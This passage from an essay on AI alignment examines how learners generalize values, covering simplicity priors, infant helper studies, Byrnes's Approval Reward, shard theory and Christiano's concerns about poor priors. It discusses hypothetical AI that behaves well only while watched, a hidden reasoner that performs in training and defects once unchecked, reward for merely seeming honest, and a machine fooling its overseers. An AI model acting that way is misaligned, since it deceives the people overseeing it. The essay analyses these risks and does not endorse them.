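If the simpler solution's loss is 0.001 higher and its coefficient is 10 lower, the right-hand side is 10,000, and the simpler solution wins until the learner has seen about 117,000 examples. The more accurate solution wins after that.

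If the two solutions fit equally well, the odds in favour of the simpler one keep growing with more data, in proportion to n^Δλ. In the red-cross example, the odds stayed at 4 to 1 even after a million examples because that calculation treated each rule as a single hypothesis. But a network can follow roughly the same rule with many different weight settings. More data eliminate the settings that are slightly off, leaving more settings around the simpler solution than around the other one.

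Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that good behaviour involves so many exceptions and fine distinctions that a shortcut satisfying most of the training data would be simpler. That may be true of human values as a whole, but it is less obvious for honesty, since "say what you believe" seems simpler than "say what you believe unless nobody can check". Simplicity can also help, as in one experiment they describe, where transformers first approached a simple solution that generalized and only later settled on a more complex one that memorized the data.

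The theory is exact only for Bayesian learning, which isn't how developers train networks. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended it to agents that learn from rewards and tested its predictions in a small maze. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. At each transition its regret fell sharply and its estimated λ rose, as the theory predicts. An agent whose training stopped at the second stage would have behaved much like the one in CoinRun, even though the cheese was placed at random in most of its training episodes.

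Nobody has shown that the same thing happens in emergent misalignment. If fine-tuning produces broad misalignment because it is simpler in this sense, we might expect the loss to be unusually flat in the directions that produce it. Nadaf instead found that the total curvature in those directions was about seven times as great as in a matched set of random directions. However, he measured it around the original model, while the theory's prediction is about the solution that fine-tuning reaches.

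## Whether human values depend on human priors

Children learn to take turns, keep promises and not hit without anyone explaining exactly where each rule stops. Some people who reason from infant learning to machine behaviour think this is because children share similar innate drives and expect similar things of other people, so they draw roughly the same lesson when a parent says "be nice to your sister". A machine without those drives and expectations might draw a different lesson from the same examples, such as "be nice while a parent is watching".

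This is the red-cross problem applied to norms instead of shapes. But the evidence from infants and chicks mostly concerns beliefs, such as the expectation that hidden objects persist. Values also need drives, such as finding pain bad or approval good, and data affect drives differently. A learner that starts without object permanence could in principle acquire it from enough video, because the video would repeatedly show hidden objects reappearing. It could also learn from video that people avoid pain, but that wouldn't make it care whether they feel any. Evidence for innate beliefs is therefore not evidence for innate drives, and a machine could match infants' knowledge of physics without having any of their motives.

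### Infants and helpers

The best-known evidence that infants have something like values comes from a 2007 experiment by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom. Infants watched a puppet try and fail to climb a steep hill. One character bumped it up and another bumped it down. Both 6- and 10-month-olds then tended to reach for the helper (Hamlin 2015, *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*).

Critics suspected that infants preferred whichever character they associated with the climber's bouncing. In 2012, *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* reported that infants' preferences in this show were easy to shift, and argued that simple associations could explain their choices. Hamlin responded with experiments that tested bouncing against a social cue, and concluded that infants' preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal.

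Other researchers then struggled to replicate the result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the study with animated videos, older infants and detailed advice from Hamlin. Only 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper, though a sample that small can't rule out a true rate of about two in three. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a replication with hundreds of infants across dozens of laboratories, also found evidence against a preference for helpers in the hill show. It concluded that the effect is weaker than earlier estimates, develops later, or doesn't exist.

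*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) found the same preference using a different show. Over Zoom, 11-month-olds watched videos of a toy bear that loses its ball. One rabbit always rolled the ball back, and another always ran off with it. When the two rabbits later appeared side by side, 22 of 24 infants looked longer at the helper. If infants had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 28,000 experiments.

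A single lapse by one of the rabbits was enough to make the preference weak or undetectable:

| What the infants saw | Infants | Looked longer at the more helpful rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Both rabbits always behaved the same way | 24 | 22 |
| One rabbit acted out of character on its last turn of five | 48 | 27 |
| One rabbit acted out of character on its first turn of five | 69 | 35 |

In the second experiment, infants still looked at the more helpful rabbit for longer on average, 12.0 seconds versus 9.6. But it got 54% of their looking time, which was not reliably above half. They also didn't look reliably longer when the rabbit changed its behaviour, so they may not have noticed the change.

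Woo and colleagues point out that analyses combining many studies, including failed replications, still find an overall preference for helpers. The preference is probably real in some settings, but fragile. Its fragility matters for the argument about norms because real parents and siblings are never as consistent as these rabbits, and a preference that one lapse can upset would not help a child much in working out whom to imitate.

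Even a robust preference for helpers wouldn't show that infants are born wanting to help. An 11-month-old has spent more than 3,000 waking hours around people, most of whom help, and so could have learned to like helpers. Liking helpers also doesn't imply wanting to help, since a completely selfish creature would prefer to be near someone who returns lost balls. Infants may instead treat helping as information about who cares about whom, as the 2026 study *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* proposes. In that case, the preference would reflect a social expectation, which is a belief rather than a value.

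### A drive for approval

A more direct case for innate drives comes from Steven Byrnes. The rewards in his innate steering subsystem may help people learn quickly, but he also thinks they are where compassion and norm-following come from. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, gives the central role to what he calls Approval Reward. It works roughly like this:

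1. Someone pays attention to a friend who is paying attention to them. If the friend seems pleased, they feel good, and if the friend seems upset, they feel bad.
2. The reaction spreads to similar situations, including ones where the friend is absent and they only imagine what the friend would think.
3. They come to take pride in following their community's norms when nobody is watching, and to shun people who break them.

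The second step makes this different from an ordinary reward. Suppose a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to end up wanting someone to notice it following the rules, but willing to break them in private. Byrnes similarly argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, because it comes only when somebody detects the lie.

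If imagining a grandmother's disappointment is enough to make a child feel bad, then the child is penalized even for lies the grandmother never discovers. "Don't lie" then fits the child's experience better than "don't get caught". On this account, the innate drive behind the feeling not only favours one hypothesis over another but also produces extra data in the situations where parents can't supply any.

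Byrnes's idea of Approval Reward also casts doubt on the premise that children learn norms from very little data. He thinks Approval Reward probably sends most people signals thousands of times a day. Even a thousand a day would come to more than 3.6 million by age ten. Children may need few explicit lessons because they get so much of this feedback.

The evidence for this drive is mostly indirect. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes cites rodent studies in which groups of cells in the hypothalamus controlled innate social reactions. He also attributes sociopathy mainly to weak approval and sympathy rewards. Sociopaths grow up among the same norms as everyone else and can learn them well enough to exploit them, so ignorance of the norms presumably doesn't explain their behavior. But nobody has switched off this reward alone and observed the effect, and sociopaths may differ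 from other people in other ways. Byrnes's preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) sketches how innate circuits could become attached to learned ideas, such as the idea of an insult, but he says these hypotheses need much more experimental data.

Some of Byrnes's readers object that the idea explains too much. He uses it to argue that somebody saves up for a car because they feel proud of the plan immediately, but one reader couldn't tell what this predicts that other drives wouldn't. A commenter on *Social drives 2*, his earlier post setting out the theory, argues that wanting approval can keep a norm going but can't start one. People even punish harmless offences, such as wearing the wrong clothes, so some other motive may be involved.

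### What a genome can find in a brain

Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that evolution can't have specified most values directly. Developers who want an AI to value trees can't write the necessary code before training, because they don't know where or how the network will represent trees. Similarly, the genome can't include a circuit that detects thoughts about death and produces fear, because there is no way to predict which neurons will represent death.

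The genome can use signals whose location is predictable. It could connect a simple detector for cute faces to cells in the retina and have the detector trigger a reward. Turner doubts that the genome could find learned concepts by their location, because the brains of people blind from birth develop a very different layout. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in their brains. If that circuit were what makes people care about others, people blind from birth wouldn't care about others. Turner puts the chance that the genome detects several interesting kinds of thought at about 3%.

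That seems too confident, because the genome doesn't need to specify exactly where the brain stores a concept. A crude innate detector could be enough if the brain connects the detector's signal to a learned concept, as in Byrnes's account of how a child comes to fear spiders. Imprinting seems to work similarly, because a chick's genes can't describe its mother in advance.

Turner and Quintin Pope later developed shard theory, which holds that values form through experience. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. After many such events, the person acquires a "friendship" influence on their decisions that becomes active in similar situations.

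The example depends on a smile already being rewarding, so shard theory also needs some innate drives, or at least earlier rewards that can be traced back to them. *Shard theory*, a review of the theory against psychology and neuroscience, criticizes it for tying values closely to the contexts in which people learned them and neglecting top-down influences that might extend a value to other contexts. For example, a child who decides that stealing is unfair may apply this to shops, games and homework without a separate reward for each.

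*The heritability of human values* criticizes shard theory from the perspective of behaviour genetics. But genes could explain some of the differences between people's values without encoding the values themselves. For example, genes that made approval feel a little better, or pain a little worse, could make people's values differ.

A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that the brain's innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode to describe, while everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. Byrnes and Turner can both accept something like this, since both think the brain learns its concepts and that evolution supplies at least some rewards. They differ mainly over how specific those rewards are. A few thousand lines would be far too few to list human values, but enough to affect which values people can easily learn.

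### A poor prior as a safety problem

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants machines to have better priors, for a reason that doesn't depend on infants or drives. He argues that a neural network's implicit prior is worse than a person's, so the network needs more data and generalizes in ways people wouldn't endorse. At first this looks like a problem only for capability, because if neural networks are what works, safe and unsafe systems will both use them and have the same handicap.

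Christiano doubts that a poor prior would handicap all systems equally. A system with a simple goal, such as raising a number, may never have to predict whether people would approve of a plan if they understood it. A system meant to serve people has to predict this all the time and has little data to check its predictions against, so a poor prior would put this more useful system at a disadvantage.

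The other danger is that a learner with a poor prior will find a better one and hand the task over to it. Christiano illustrates this with universal priors, which give some weight to every computable way of predicting. If P is universal and Q is any other computable prior, there is a constant c above zero such that, for every possible sequence of data x,

P(x) > c Q(x)

P will therefore predict nearly as well as Q given enough data, but a small c can make it predict much worse than Q when data is limited. A roundabout explanation may then do better than a direct one.

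Suppose each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its prior probability, and the true explanation of some data takes 1,000 bits to state directly. Suppose also that a program that reasons well about what is plausible takes 500 bits, and that the explanation takes only 200 more bits to state within that program. The version that uses the program then takes 700 bits in total, so the learner favours it over the direct version by 2^300 to 1, even though both fit the data equally well. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a prior that looks harmless could strongly favour a hypothesis that contains a reasoner.

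The reasoner might have its own goals and predict accurately only because doing so serves them. It could then behave very differently once nobody can check its predictions. This would be worse than choosing the wrong cue in a maze, because the reasoner would perform well in training as part of its strategy.

Christiano thinks it's unclear how serious either problem is in practice. The mathematics describes a learner that considers every possible program, whereas training a real network adjusts one set of weights step by step. Pretraining on human writing also changes the network's prior for later tasks.

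His preferred remedy is to have people supply the prior. They would judge how plausible a written set of background assumptions Z is, and what it implies about individual examples. The developers would then look for the Z that maximizes

log P(Z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z)

Here xᵢ is a question and yᵢ is its known answer. Networks would learn to imitate these human judgements, because people couldn't go through all the data themselves. For new kinds of question, people would make predictions using the best Z, and another network would learn from those predictions. People would do the extrapolating by reasoning, and each network would only have to handle the kind of question it had trained on.

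People can read only a short Z, so outperforming them would require AI help with the judging. The system could also have other goals and give the answers people would give only as long as doing so served those goals. The remedy would give the system human judgements about what is likely, but would not by itself give it human motives.

### Knowing a norm and caring about it

Language models may already have much of the human prior that matters for values, because they learn from human writing. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) argues that people's values are mainly concepts they learn from language, which rewards then connect to behaviour. If so, a model can learn what people mean by fairness or betrayal without the innate drives that the hypothalamus helps produce in humans.

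Byrnes agrees that language models behave to some extent as if they wanted approval, because they imitate people who do. Many people find this reassuring, while others expect the resemblance to break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side because he doesn't expect language models to lead to artificial general intelligence. He believes that imitation can't take a system far beyond existing human knowledge. Models solved open mathematical problems in 2026, which weakens this reason for setting language models aside. But developers also train such models with rewards, and Byrnes expects ruthless behaviour to come from pursuing rewards rather than from imitation.

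A model can learn a norm from human writing without becoming inclined to follow it. *Computational anatomy of human values* treats learning a value and connecting it to behaviour as separate processes. A skilled con artist, for example, understands trust very well but exploits it. Similarly, some models already trained on human writing began recommending crimes after further training on insecure code.

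According to a comment on *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, pretraining gives a language model many possible ways to behave, later training with rewards selects among them, and any goals are only implicit in the selected behaviour. This makes one version of the argument from values less plausible, because a model trained on human writing doesn't have to invent its goals from nothing. However, being honest and seeming honest are both familiar human ideas, and a developer who rewards answers that look honest may be rewarding both.

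A model might not need a human drive if its good habits were stable enough. Someone who returns a lost wallet out of habit has still returned it. For safety, the habit has to last when circumstances change, and reading about honesty doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Human drives with bad results

People who share the same innate drives still disagree about how far their values extend. In a survey in Afghanistan, quoted in a discussion of *Social drives 1*, 65% of respondents said they would save the life of a surrendering enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them, while 31% said they would not. Both groups presumably thought saving lives is usually good, but they disagreed about whether this applied to the enemy fighter.

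Byrnes's theory also predicts some of the ways human values go wrong. He thinks almost everyone will proudly adopt and enforce any norm if the people they admire do so. Such a drive stabilizes either honest courts or persecution, depending on the society, so it can explain why people in a community share norms but not why those norms would be good.

Giving a machine the same drive would therefore not determine whose approval it sought, and the drive might not work as it does in people. Byrnes has strong concerns about this. They overlap with those of a reader who pointed out that people can't edit their own minds and find it hard to fool everyone around them for long. A capable machine might be able to edit its own mind and keep fooling the people around it.
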